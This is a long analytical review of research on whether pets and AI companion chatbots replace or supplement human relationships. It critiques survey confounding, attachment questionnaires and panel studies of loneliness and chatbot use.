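Researchers usually address such differences by comparing pet owners with non-owners who are similar in other respects. *Exploring the differences between pet and non-pet owners* (Saunders, Parast and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in a survey of 42,044 Californians, the two groups differed in many ways, including gender, age, race, living arrangements and income. Many of these factors affect health, so a simple comparison of the groups can make the benefits of owning a house look like benefits of owning a pet.

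Adjustment sometimes removes an apparent benefit. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Powell and others that followed people who acquired a dog and groups who did not. Acquiring a dog seemed to reduce loneliness, but the effect vanished when the researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics. In other studies adjustment barely changed the result. The English women with pets remained lonelier after Pikhartova and colleagues adjusted for age, marital status, income and health. In Switzerland, people with a pet or regular contact with animals scored 2.32 for loneliness and people with neither scored 2.35, almost no difference even before adjustment.

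The standard controls omit the most important one, how lonely people were before they got a pet, and usually omit personality too. The University of Kent's *New study proves pets increase human life satisfaction and wellbeing* reports that pet owners tend to be more open, conscientious and extroverted than people without pets. An extrovert may be less lonely with or without a dog, and adjusting for income does not correct for that.

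Researchers can also adjust for too much. Pikhartova and colleagues controlled for close relationships and membership of clubs and other groups, and Marti and colleagues controlled for help from other people. But a pet can change its owner's relationships. A dog might introduce its owner to the neighbours, or a pet might draw its owner away from friends. A model that holds relationships constant removes the effects of these changes, which matter most for whether companions replace people, and gives an estimate closer to the pet's direct effect.

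### Following people who acquire a dog

A better approach is to start with people who have no pet and see what happens to those who get one. In a 2017 study that Kretzler and colleagues include, Antonacopoulos spent eight months following 139 Canadians who began without dogs, some of whom got one. The new dog owners became less lonely than the others on a single question about the past week, but not on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale.

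This split result may be due to chance. If acquiring a dog had no effect and the two measures were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result would be almost 10%. The measures may also capture different things. Pikhartova and colleagues avoided a single yes-or-no question about the past week because older people may be reluctant to admit to loneliness and because one week can be unrepresentative. But that kind of question has the advantage of letting people count a dog's company. Two of the three questions in the short UCLA version are about how often people feel left out and isolated from others, and a dog may do little about either. Only the third, about lacking companionship, clearly allows for an animal's company.

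Neither measure overcomes the study's main weakness, which is that participants chose whether to get a dog. Someone who has just moved in with a partner or settled into a new job may feel able to take on a puppy and also feel less lonely. Kretzler and colleagues rated the study as having lost more than a fifth of its participants and not having adjusted for such differences. Marti and colleagues cite several other studies that followed new owners over time and found no reduction in loneliness compared with people who had no pet.

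McConnell and colleagues describe a study with a more positive result, in which people who adopted an animal from a shelter felt less depressed two months later. The improvement was larger among those who saw more supportive qualities in their new pet. However, people may visit a shelter when they feel especially low, and many would have felt better two months later anyway. A convincing test would need a comparison group of people who wanted a pet but did not get one, ideally with pets assigned at random, as in the few randomised studies of pets.

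### Can helpful neighbours reveal what pets do?

Economists have tried to get round the problem without an experiment. In *The Value of Pets*, Gmeiner and Gschwandtner (2025) used an instrumental variable, as Gentzkow did with internet access at work. They looked for something that makes people more or less likely to have a pet but affects the outcome in no other way. Their instrument comes from a survey question about how often people and their neighbours watch over one another's property when someone is away. They measured life satisfaction, not loneliness.

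The method divides the difference in life satisfaction between neighbourhoods by the difference in pet ownership. Suppose people in watchful neighbourhoods are 10 percentage points more likely to have a pet and, on average, 0.3 points more satisfied with life. If pets are the only reason for the difference in satisfaction, having a pet must raise satisfaction by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3 points. But if 0.2 of those 0.3 points come from the pleasure of having helpful neighbours, the effect of a pet is 1 point. Dividing by 0.1 makes any error in the assumption ten times larger.

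AccuWeather's *Pets could boost wellbeing as much as a wife or husband* quotes Gschwandtner as saying the instrument must be one that "is not correlated with life satisfaction". More exactly, any link it has with life satisfaction must come only through pets. That is hard to believe of helpful neighbours, who are probably pleasant to live among. Gmeiner and Gschwandtner controlled for people's existing relationships with their neighbours, which should remove part of the problem, but only as far as the survey questions capture those relationships.

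Pets may also improve relations with neighbours. McConnell and colleagues cite research in which daily dog walks led to conversations with neighbours and made people more comfortable asking for favours. In the Australian panel, owners were more likely than non-owners to chat with their neighbours. If dog walking leads neighbours to watch over each other's houses, the instrument is partly a result of having a pet, and it cannot separate the effect of the pet from the characteristics of the person who chose it.

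The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. Countryfile's *pets make you as happy as a pay rise* puts the gain from having a pet at three to four points on a seven-point scale, worth up to £70,000 a year. That is more than twice the standard deviation of life satisfaction in the Canadian survey, which was about 1.4 points. Yet Canadian women with pets were less satisfied than women without, and men differed hardly at all. Both results could hold for the average owner only if owners would have been far less happy than everyone else without their pets. The estimate may instead apply only to people whose decision to have a pet depends on their neighbours, but it is not clear why they would gain so much.

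The instrument assumes that watchful neighbours affect life satisfaction only through pet ownership. Researchers could test this with tenants whose leases forbid pets. If those with watchful neighbours are more satisfied with their lives, pets cannot be the reason, and the instrument is invalid. Until it passes such a test, Gschwandtner's "resounding 'Yes'" to the question of whether pets are good for people is stronger than the evidence supports.

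### The dispute over the "pet effect"

The "pet effect" is the idea that living with a pet makes people healthier and happier. In *The Impact of Pets on Human Health and Psychological Well-Being*, the psychologist Harold Herzog (2011) called a general pet effect "not a fact but an unsubstantiated hypothesis". He argued that some studies had found owners better off, while others had found them no better off, or worse off. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Pet Owners Healthier and Happier?*, he blamed the conflicting results on small and uniform samples, missing control groups and reliance on people's own reports, and pointed out that very few researchers had run experiments.

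In *Miffy and me*, Franklin recounts a 2015 review by Gilbey and Tani that found no convincing evidence that companion animals relieve loneliness, except perhaps in animal-assisted therapy. Franklin blames the questionnaires, which he thinks overlook how complex the bond between a person and an animal can be. This is a fair complaint about a one-question measure of loneliness, but it doesn't support the claim that pets reduce loneliness in general. If the benefit is too complex for any questionnaire to capture, nobody has shown that it is common.

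McConnell and colleagues are the main recent defenders of the pet effect. They acknowledge, citing Herzog, that some research has produced "mixed or null findings", and that pets are expensive and can injure people and cause conflict. But they put more weight on experiments than on surveys. In one experiment, pet owners wrote about a time when others had rejected them, then spent five minutes drawing a map, writing about their best friend or writing about their favourite pet. Those who drew the map ended with a weaker sense of belonging and lower self-esteem than they had started with, but those who wrote about a friend or a pet did not.

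Because the researchers assigned the tasks at random, this is good evidence that thinking about a pet can soften the effect of a rejection. But every participant already had a pet, so the experiment does not show that owners cope better than people without one, who could get the same protection by thinking of a friend. It also lasted only a few minutes, and loneliness may last for years. The strongest evidence for the pet effect therefore concerns brief changes in mood, while the surveys Herzog criticises concern lasting differences between groups. Herzog and supporters of the pet effect can both be right about their own evidence.

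McConnell and colleagues state that pet owners are less lonely than non-owners, which goes beyond what the experiments show. They cite two publications by McConnell's own team. Kretzler and colleagues list the 2011 study as a survey of 217 people in which owners scored lower for loneliness, but the p-value was just below 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The English and Swiss surveys, which were at least ten times as large, do not support the claim.

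### Money and missing studies

Companies that sell pet food and veterinary products have paid for much of the research. According to Scientific American's *Are Pets Good for Health?*, the pet-food company Mars began a partnership with the US National Institutes of Health in 2008, contributing $250,000 in the first year alongside the government's $1.75 million. In 2010 pet companies set up the Human Animal Bond Research Institute, which has since spent more than $3 million on research. Its founding director, Steven Feldman, told a conference of pet bloggers in 2014 that "we're going to use science to prove" that pets make the world better.

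Herzog told Scientific American that he had seen little sign of the money changing results, and that the industry had mostly funded "pretty good studies". Megan Mueller, whose work on teenagers went against the pet effect, has received industry funding for some of her research and said she had never felt pressure to produce a particular finding. James Serpell was more ambivalent. Mars's research institute paid for his early studies, and he said that a researcher whose results disappoint a sponsor will probably not get the next grant, and that companies avoid subjects such as dog bites. Feldman acknowledged that the institute may choose to emphasise positive findings. McConnell and colleagues list federal grants and no conflicts of interest.

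Researchers may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Kretzler and colleagues included only articles from peer-reviewed journals, so their review could not pick up such studies. If null results had mostly gone unpublished, the small studies that did appear should mostly report large benefits, because only a large difference reaches significance in a small sample. But four of the smallest studies of adults in the review, with 68, 96, 132 and 148 participants, all found no significant overall difference in loneliness. For this question, favourable interpretation seems a bigger problem than missing studies. In an early example, Zasloff and Kidd concluded that pets diminish loneliness, although their comparison found no difference between owners and non-owners.

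News coverage and owners' own experience sustain the belief that pets help people. In a 2021 survey by Feldman's institute, nearly nine in ten owners said that their pets benefited their mental health, and Feldman suggested that they "might be on to something". During the pandemic, 66% of the 5,061 dog and cat owners surveyed said that their pet made them less lonely, but they had to guess how lonely they would have been without it.

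## Whether support from a pet stands in for support from people

Surveys of pet ownership group people who barely notice their pets with people who confide in them. If pets replace people, they are more likely to do so for owners who confide in them, and a comparison of owners with non-owners could easily miss this. Some researchers therefore measure how attached owners are to their pets, or how much support they get from them, and check whether the most attached owners get less support from other people. These researchers have reached opposite conclusions, partly because their questionnaires measure different things.

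### Evidence that pets add to human support

In *Friends with Benefits* (2011), McConnell and four co-authors argue that pets supplement human support. They report three studies, the last of which is the rejection experiment. In the first, a survey of 217 adults, owners had higher self-esteem than non-owners and exercised more. The team measured closeness with pairs of overlapping circles, as De Freitas and colleagues later did with Replika users. Owners felt about as close to the important people in their lives as to their animals, and the team saw no sign that people relied more on pets when they had less human support. But owners were also more conscientious than non-owners and less fearful in close relationships, so the groups may have differed before anyone got a pet.

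In the second study, 56 dog owners, nine in ten of them women, rated how well their dog met social needs such as belonging and self-esteem. Owners whose dogs met these needs better reported higher wellbeing, even after the researchers controlled for support from people. McConnell's team concluded that support from dogs complements support from people rather than competing with it.

A study of 56 owners is too small to rule out competition between support from dogs and support from people. If the true correlation between the two were −0.2, meaning that owners who got more from their dogs tended to get somewhat less from people, a study of this size would detect it less than a third of the time. Contented people may also rate everything generously, including their dog and their own wellbeing.

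Bonas, McNicholas and Collis (2000) asked 90 British participants to rate their relationships with both people and pets, using a questionnaire designed for human relationships. People provided more support overall, but pets caused less conflict. Dogs scored higher than people for companionship, for nurturance (how much the owner looks after the other party) and for reliable alliance (how sure the owner is that the relationship will last). The analysis was flawed because it treated the 244 relationships with pets as if each came from a different person and lumped all the human relationships together.

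Turcsán and colleagues repeated the study with 717 Hungarian dog owners surveyed in 2011–13 and 2022–23. Each owner answered 39 questions, grouped into 13 scales, about a favourite dog, a best friend, a romantic partner, close relatives and, in the later survey, a child. Owners rated the dog's overall support far above that of their closest relative and best friend, slightly above their partner's and level with their child's. They rated their partner clearly above the dog only on intimacy, which covers sharing secrets and private feelings.

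The researchers then checked whether owners who rated their dog highly gave people low ratings, and found no such pattern on any scale. The correlations between ratings of dogs and ratings of people ran from 0.08 to 0.51, and were strongest on average for reliable alliance (0.38) and nurturance (0.37). An owner who felt sure of her best friend tended to feel sure of her dog as well. Except for ratings of children, these comparisons involved roughly 500 owners or more, so even where the measured correlation was weakest, the true one is unlikely to be negative among owners like those who took part.

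### Evidence that pets stand in for people

Other research has linked strong attachment to pets with a shortage of human company. Turcsán and colleagues cite a 1990 study of American adults by Stallones and others, in which people with fewer human relationships scored higher on pet attachment. They also cite Bonas and colleagues for the finding that such people are more likely to own a pet, so that study has evidence for both sides. In other work, attachment was stronger among single people, newlyweds and parents whose children had left home. The usual explanation is that these groups get less affection from other sources, which fits single people better than newlyweds.

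Turcsán and colleagues' own data contain a hint of the same thing. Owners without children rated their dogs higher for companionship and felt more affection for them than owners with children did. A dog may partly take the place of a child, or parents may have less time for the dog.

Duvall Antonacopoulos and Pychyl (2010), in *An Examination of the Potential Role of Pet Ownership, Human Social Support*, looked most closely at how support from pets and from people combine. In their sample of 132 Canadians living alone, dog owners with plenty of human support were less lonely than people without pets. Attachment to a pet did not predict loneliness or depression across the whole sample. But among owners with little human support, those most attached to their pets were lonelier and more depressed than those less attached.

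If a close bond with a pet made up for missing friends, owners with little support from people should have benefited most from it. The opposite pattern could mean that people devoted to their pets had let friendships go, which would be substitution, or that the loneliest people became most attached to their animals. The result depends on few people, since the sample of 132 also included non-owners and owners with good support.

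Azkona (2025), in *The Impact of Psychosocial Factors on the Human—Pet Bond*, surveyed 298 pet owners in Spain with the Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale, the most common questionnaire in this field. Owners rate how far they agree with 23 statements, which form three subscales: general attachment (emotional closeness), person substitution (the pet's emotional role in the owner's life), and animal rights (the pet's moral status and place in the household). The table shows how each subscale correlated with support from other people and with loneliness. Only the two correlations marked with an asterisk were statistically significant.

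| Subscale | Dog owners (189): support | Dog owners: loneliness | Cat owners (109): support | Cat owners: loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General attachment | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Person substitution | −0.24* | 0.22* | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Animal rights | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Azkona concludes that dog owners with less support may form compensatory bonds with their dogs, and that cat owners show no such pattern. The evidence for this difference between species is weaker than the conclusion suggests. For loneliness, the correlation among cat owners (0.18) is nearly as large as the one among dog owners (0.22), and it was not statistically significant mainly because there were fewer cat owners. The correlations differ more for support, but with samples of this size that difference could still be due to chance.

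Of the 189 dog owners in the survey, 171 had a high level of support and only one had a low level, so Azkona was mostly comparing well-supported people with very well-supported people. After he adjusted for age, gender, living arrangements and other factors, owners with less support still scored slightly higher for person substitution, but loneliness was no longer associated with the score.

The wider literature is split. Northrope, Shnookal and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Attachment to Pets and Mental Health and Wellbeing*, reviewed 116 studies. Stronger attachment was associated with better mental health in 15 of them and with worse mental health in 22, while 33 found no relationship and 36 had mixed results. The rest measured styles of attachment rather than its strength. The review lists seven studies in which more attached owners were lonelier, six that found no relationship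 between attachment and loneliness, and two, both of children or teenagers, in which more attached owners were less lonely.

### How the questionnaires shape the answer

In Azkona's survey, how close owners felt to their dogs was almost unrelated to how much support they had or how lonely they were. The link appeared only in the person substitution subscale, where some statements compare the pet with people. One says that the pet means more to the owner than any of their friends, and another that the owner loves the pet because it is more loyal than most of the people in their life.

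Suppose two women love their cats equally, but one has three close friends and the other fell out with hers last year. The woman without friends will agree more readily that her cat means more to her than any friend does. She will therefore score higher for person substitution and lower for human support, even though the cat did not affect her friendships.

A statement like this measures the gap between an owner's bond with a pet and their bond with friends. Even if the two bonds were unrelated, and varied equally from person to person, the gap would correlate at about −0.7 with the bond with friends. Azkona's correlation of −0.24 is much weaker, probably in part because only some of the statements make the comparison. Others concern confiding in the pet, which a person can do while also confiding in friends, or enjoying showing people photographs of it, which requires other people. A high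 score is therefore hard to interpret, and the statements are not enough to justify the subscale's name.

Turcsán and colleagues avoided this problem by having owners rate the dog and each person separately. But owners may not hold dogs and people to the same standard. One of the 13 scales covers how much the dog or person teaches the owner new things, helps to fix things and helps to get things done. Owners rated their dogs about as highly on this scale as their closest relative and their best friend, although dogs can teach and help with far fewer things than people can. Turcsán and colleagues suggest that owners compare each partner with their ideal for that kind of partner, so a very helpful dog gets the same rating as a fairly helpful sister.

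Owners may judge dogs more leniently than people, so it is risky to rank dogs above relatives on the basis of their ratings. The same applies to the surveys in which Replika users rated the app above a close friend. Leniency is less of a problem for correlations between support from dogs and support from people, because if every owner is lenient by the same amount, the ranking can change but the correlation does not. The correlation would be distorted only if leniency depended on the owner's experience of people, for instance if owners whose friends had let them down were especially impressed by a dog's loyalty.

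Recruiting volunteers can also make samples unrepresentative. Turcsán and colleagues advertised on social media; 90% of respondents were women, and most had a romantic partner. Such advertisements also attract devoted owners. In one Hungarian survey of volunteers, 62% agreed that their dog was more important to them than any human being, compared with 12% in a representative Hungarian survey. Northrope and colleagues note that in several studies so many owners scored near the top of the attachment scale that it barely distinguished between them. In such a sample, a relationship between attachment and human support, whether positive or negative, would look weaker than it is.

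Turcsán and colleagues also had owners rate only the people closest to them, so the ratings could miss the loss of other relationships. An owner who had given up a weekly choir practice and lost touch with two old colleagues because of her dog could still give her best friend top marks on every scale. The researchers acknowledge that people with fewer bonds overall may be closer to their dogs, and that they cannot tell from their data whether this is true.

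Their method also leaves out the owners whose dogs are most likely to stand in for people. Participants rated a partner, friend or child only if they had one, so a single man who treats his dog as his partner is left out of the correlation between ratings of dogs and partners. That correlation can show whether people with a disappointing partner get more from their dogs, but not whether people with no partner do.

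### What the correlations leave open

A positive correlation between support from pets and support from people, or between hours with a chatbot and hours with friends, is weak evidence against substitution because something else about the person may drive both. For example, many people bring the same expectations to all their relationships. Price, Bourke and Davies (2026), in *The Deep Affectional Bond Between Humans and Their Animal Companions*, asked 517 cat and dog owners how anxious they were about close relationships with people and with pets, and how much they avoided such relationships. Their answers about people and pets tended to go together.

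Owners' ratings of their dogs and their best friends can be positively correlated even if, general warmth aside, owners who get more from their dogs get less from their friends. Suppose that general warmth accounts for half of the variation in each rating, and that the remaining halves have a correlation of −0.4. The overall correlation would be 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3, which is well inside the range that Turcsán and colleagues read as evidence that dogs complement people.

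A negative correlation between closeness to a pet and support from people is also hard to interpret. A man with few friends and a very close bond with his dog may have spent so many evenings at home with the dog that his friends stopped calling, which would be substitution. He may have lost touch with them when he changed cities and grown close to the dog afterwards, which would be compensation. Or he may have always found it hard to trust people, which left him with few friends and made an animal's company attractive.

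Some evidence favours the last account. Northrope and colleagues describe several studies in which people who were insecure in their human relationships, because they feared abandonment or disliked closeness, were more strongly attached to their pets. In two of these studies, dog owners who were more attached to their dogs had worse mental health, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers took this insecurity into account. This undermines the idea that the bond itself does harm, although insecurity and losing friends could also make each other worse.

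To tell the three histories apart, researchers would need to know what happened first, but almost all the studies in the review questioned people only once. Two followed people over time, and neither found that attachment to a pet was associated with mental health. Northrope and colleagues conclude that whether pets substitute for human relationships or complement them is still an open question.

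### Scales for attachment to AI

One of the new questionnaires on attachment to AI has almost the same problem as the Lexington scale. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025), in *Attachment to artificial intelligence*, developed the 15-item AI Attachment Scale in five studies with 1,259 people from Singapore and the United States. The scale measures emotional closeness, social substitution and normative regard, which means treating AI with respect. These three parts count equally toward the total score, so a third of it comes from social substitution.

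In *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, Lakhan (2026) found that people with high scores on the social substitution subscale were lonelier, but loneliness was not associated with overall attachment. Azkona's survey of dog owners also found that loneliness was associated with the substitution subscale but not with emotional closeness.

One statement from the subscale, quoted in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), helps to explain why. Respondents say whether they sometimes turn to AI when they need "someone to talk to". Unlike the Lexington statements, this one does not compare AI with people. But people who always have company seldom need someone to talk to and so have little reason to agree, which means the statement partly measures loneliness. Respondents can also agree without having given up any human contact, like the nurse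 who talks to a chatbot at four in the morning.

Some surveys compare AI companions with people directly. Khazanah Research Institute describes a study of almost 3,000 people that included users who chatted with AI as a romantic partner. Of these users, 21% preferred communicating with AI over a real person, 42% found AI easier to talk to and 31% felt that it understood them better. As with the statement about a pet meaning more than any friend, these answers don't show whether the AI is especially good or the people in the user's life are especially disappointing. Someone who finds a chatbot easier to talk to may also still talk mostly to people.

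Other AI scales leave out human relationships. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them and adds another, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory. Yang and Oshio adapted measures of adult attachment style to create the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale. Hu and others based a scale on the behaviour that marks an attachment bond.

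| Scale | What it measures | Part that concerns other people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Attachment Scale (Kasturiratna and Hartanto) | Emotional closeness, social substitution, normative regard | Social substitution |
| Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (Yang and Oshio) | Anxiety about the AI's responses, avoidance of closeness with it | None |
| Hu and others' scale | Secure base, safe haven, proximity seeking, separation distress | None |
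| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (Chen, Xue and colleagues) | Belief that the bond is genuine, separation anxiety, confiding, romantic intimacy | None |

Researchers who use one of the last three scales could measure human support separately and compare it with support from a chatbot without assuming the answer in advance. The remaining problems from pet research would still apply. Yang and Oshio's two dimensions are the ones Price and colleagues measured, and people who are anxious with both friends and pets may well be anxious with chatbots too. According to a Waseda University summary, nearly 75% of participants in Yang and Oshio's research turned to AI for advice and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence, but many people who would never call a chatbot a friend could say the same.

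Chen, Xue and colleagues based the statements in their scale on interviews with 52 Chinese users, 45 of them women, who already had an emotional relationship with AI. They tested the scale on 673 people. Scores averaged 2.2 out of 5 among those who saw AI as a tool or assistant and 4.2 among those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative, so the scale separates casual users from attached ones. But the researchers dropped every statement where disagreement would have indicated a stronger bond, because those statements formed a separate cluster. As a result, people who tend to agree with any statement will get high scores. They will probably also agree that their friends are supportive, which would make AI and human support look complementary.

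The closest AI counterpart to the Canadian study of people living alone is *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026), which surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. Users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale, which usually runs from 3 to 9. The gap was 1.6 points among people with few friends and relatives to turn to (at the lower quartile) and 0.7 among those with many (at the upper quartile). In the Canadian study, by contrast, dog owners' advantage over non-owners appeared among people with plenty of human support.

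The two studies agree more closely on how the strength of the bond relates to loneliness. Guangzhou users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI, for instance those who became upset when it was unavailable, were lonelier. In the Canadian study, strong attachment to a pet was associated with loneliness only among owners with little human support. One explanation for both results is that many people enjoy a companion's company, and the loneliest of them come to need it most.

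The apparent benefit in Guangzhou fits compensation, because AI seemed to help people with the fewest human ties most. But Chen, Yang and Chang surveyed a non-random sample only once, and they compared users with non-users who had equally large networks. Like the pet surveys that adjusted for relationships, this comparison would have left out any harm from companions reducing their users' human contact.

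## Whether loneliness leads people to AI companions or follows from them

uOttawa surveyed 39,761 Ontario pupils in grades 4 to 12 from May 2025 to March 2026. One in five had used AI for emotional needs, and these pupils were more likely than their classmates to feel isolated, to have serious emotional problems and to doubt that they mattered to others. Isolated pupils may seek out chatbots, chatbots may leave pupils more isolated, or something else, such as bullying, may lead to both isolation and chatbot use.

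Dolan (2025) reports in *Do chatbots fill a social void?* that Arthur Herbener and Malene Damholdt of Aarhus University surveyed 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools. Of these, 234 (14.6%) said they had had a "friend-like" conversation with a chatbot in the past month. Judging by the students' own descriptions, most of these conversations were practical. Only 39 students (2.4%) had chatted socially or looked for emotional support. These 39 were lonelier, and felt less supported by other people, than both the students who used chatbots for practical purposes and those who did not use them.

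The 39 students were more likely to start a conversation when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or wanted to confide in someone. Seeing the chatbot as a friend did not predict use, and Herbener concluded that these students mostly used it to cope with bad feelings. This suggests that loneliness comes before chatbot use, but earlier use might have made the students lonelier. The group is also very small, and students interested in chatbots may have been more likely to answer the survey.

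### How a panel study separates the two directions

In a panel study, researchers question the same people several times, and each round is called a wave. Let L be a person's loneliness at one wave and U their chatbot use. Researchers estimate two equations together:

- Loneliness at the next wave = a × L + b × U
- Chatbot use at the next wave = c × U + d × L

Statisticians call this a cross-lagged panel model. The numbers a and c measure how far loneliness and use carry over from one wave to the next. The number b shows whether, among people equally lonely now, the heavier users are lonelier at the next wave. The number d shows whether, among people who use chatbots equally now, the lonelier ones use them more at the next wave. If loneliness leads people to chatbots but chatbots do not affect loneliness, d is positive and b is zero. If the effect runs only the other way, with chatbots making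 people lonelier, b is positive and d is zero, and if both effects occur, b and d are both positive.

The model can give a misleading estimate when people differ in how lonely they usually are. Suppose Anna usually scores 7 out of 10 for loneliness and talks to a chatbot for five hours a week, while Ben usually scores 3 and talks to one for an hour. The chatbot has no effect on either of them. At the first wave Anna is having a good month and Ben a bad one, so both score 5. By the next wave they are back to 7 and 3. The estimate of b will be positive because Anna, the heavier user, became lonelier than Ben after starting with the same score.

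One remedy is to estimate each person's usual levels of loneliness and chatbot use, and to apply the two equations only to departures from those levels. Researchers then test whether Anna is lonelier than usual after a period in which she used the chatbot more than usual. This version, the random-intercept model, removes the influence of personal characteristics that stay the same throughout the study, such as temperament or a lifelong difficulty in making friends.

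*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* draws on four waves of data, collected between 2011 and 2022, from 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98. When people used the internet socially more than they usually did, they tended to be slightly less lonely than usual at the next wave. An increase of one standard deviation in use went with a fall of 0.07 standard deviations in loneliness. Loneliness did not predict later internet use. The number of people participants were often in touch with did not explain the link.

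Comparing people with themselves over time does not rule out causes that change during the study. A man whose marriage is slowly failing may become lonelier over the year and also talk to a chatbot more, and which change appears first in the surveys may depend on which he notices first. Surveys can also be too far apart to detect short effects. If a chatbot affects someone's mood for three days, a survey every four months will probably miss it.

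### A year of chatbot use in four countries

The largest panel study of social chatbot use is Folk and Dunn's (2026) *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least once. Half were in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40.

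At each wave, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months, including asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use at each wave. Many of them would not count as users of AI companions, since the measure included people who had only asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs. Participants also rated how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt over the same period, and completed a broader measure of how socially connected they felt.

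People who felt more emotionally isolated at one wave tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased use predicted greater isolation after another four months. Only half of this pattern appeared with the broader measure.

| Measure | Do worse scores predict more chatbot use later? | Does more chatbot use predict worse scores later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
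| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, because it holds on both measures. Folk and Dunn caution against strong conclusions because their analysis was exploratory, looking for patterns more than testing one prediction fixed in advance. They examined two directions on two measures, so one of the significant results could be a fluke, most likely the link from chatbot use to later loneliness, which appeared on only one measure.

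Dunn offers a different explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She describes social connection as part of a fairly stable self-image, and she would not expect a few months of chatbot use to change it. Feelings of isolation change more easily, so an effect would show up there first. If people's answers on the broader measure hardly changed during the year, there was little change for chatbot use to predict.

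The Canadian study of new dog owners found a similar split, with less loneliness on a single question but not on the 20-item UCLA scale. The companion seemed helpful there and harmful in Folk and Dunn's data, but in both cases only the single question showed a change. That fits Dunn's explanation, but it also fits the possibility that one-question measures, which are noisier, produce more flukes.

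Scores on the full UCLA loneliness scale can change within a year, however. In *Companion dog acquisition and mental well-being*, Powell, Edwards and colleagues (2019) gave it to 71 people in Sydney: 17 who were about to get a dog, 29 who wanted one but agreed to wait until the study was over, and 25 who had no plans to get one. Over eight months, the new owners' loneliness fell by about 7 points on the 0-to-60 scale. As noted earlier, the apparent benefit disappeared after adjustment for education, and 17 new owners are too few to show which analysis is right. Still, a fall that large makes it harder to assume that a broad measure will always be too stable to respond to a companion.

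Folk and Dunn also took account of major events in participants' lives, such as moving house, breaking up, starting a steady relationship or becoming a parent. This weakens the rival explanation that a sudden upheaval both makes people lonely and leads them to use chatbots. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. Slower troubles, such as a depression that builds over a year, could still explain both loneliness and chatbot use.

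Participants described the previous four months as a whole, so the surveys can't show the order of events within that period. If a woman felt lonely in January, talked to a chatbot in February and felt worse in March, she would have reported all of it in the same survey, and her answers would show only that loneliness and use occurred together. Many participants also dropped out; 979 of the 2,149 completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three. Anyone who answered only once contributes nothing to an estimate of change.

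### Whether the two effects make a spiral

Loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other without both continuing to rise. In the invented example below, a bad spell raises someone's loneliness 10 points above its usual level. Half of any departure from the usual level carries over to the next wave (a and c are 0.5), and each point above the usual level in loneliness or use adds 0.2 points to the other (b and d are 0.2).

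| Invented example: points above the person's usual level | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, if chatbot use adds to it | 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot use | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Loneliness, if chatbot use has no effect on it | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The chatbot slows the recovery but doesn't stop it, and by the fourth wave the person's loneliness is about 50% further above its usual level than it would otherwise have been. In these equations, loneliness and use would grow without limit only if the carry-over and the cross-effect added up to more than 1. In Folk and Dunn's study, average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year, so there is no sign of a general spiral, although a small group could be in one without noticeably changing the average.

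A Chinese panel study suggests that feeling supported by chatbots may both reduce and increase loneliness. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, followed 1,200 students at four colleges over three waves about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely at the third. But students who felt more supported also became more anxious about dealing with people by the next wave, and socially anxious students became lonelier.

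The fall in loneliness was significant only among students who had felt well supported by family and friends at the start. The survey of older people in Guangzhou found the opposite pattern, with the largest gap in loneliness between AI users and non-users among people with few human ties. The two groups differ in age and circumstances, and Hu measured how supported students felt by a chatbot, which is not the same as how much they used one.

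Hu presents the results as predictions over time, not as evidence of a mechanism within each student, so lasting differences like those between Anna and Ben could have produced some of them. Hu also recruited whole classes without recording which class each student was in. Classmates tend to resemble one another, so 1,200 students recruited this way provide less information than 1,200 unrelated students, and the results look more certain than they are.

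### Which Character.AI users do worse

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. The study measured their wellbeing with six questions, one of them about loneliness.

The researchers identified companionship use in three ways. They asked participants for their main reason for using chatbots, and 11.8% chose companionship. They looked for words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" in participants' descriptions of the chatbot they used most, and found them in 51%. They also used language models to help classify chat histories donated by 237 participants, which contained 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. Users sought emotional or social support in about 80% of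 the sessions. Asking people only for their main reason for using a chatbot will therefore miss much of this use. Transcripts can also overstate it, because a romance on Character.AI may be part of a story the user is making up.

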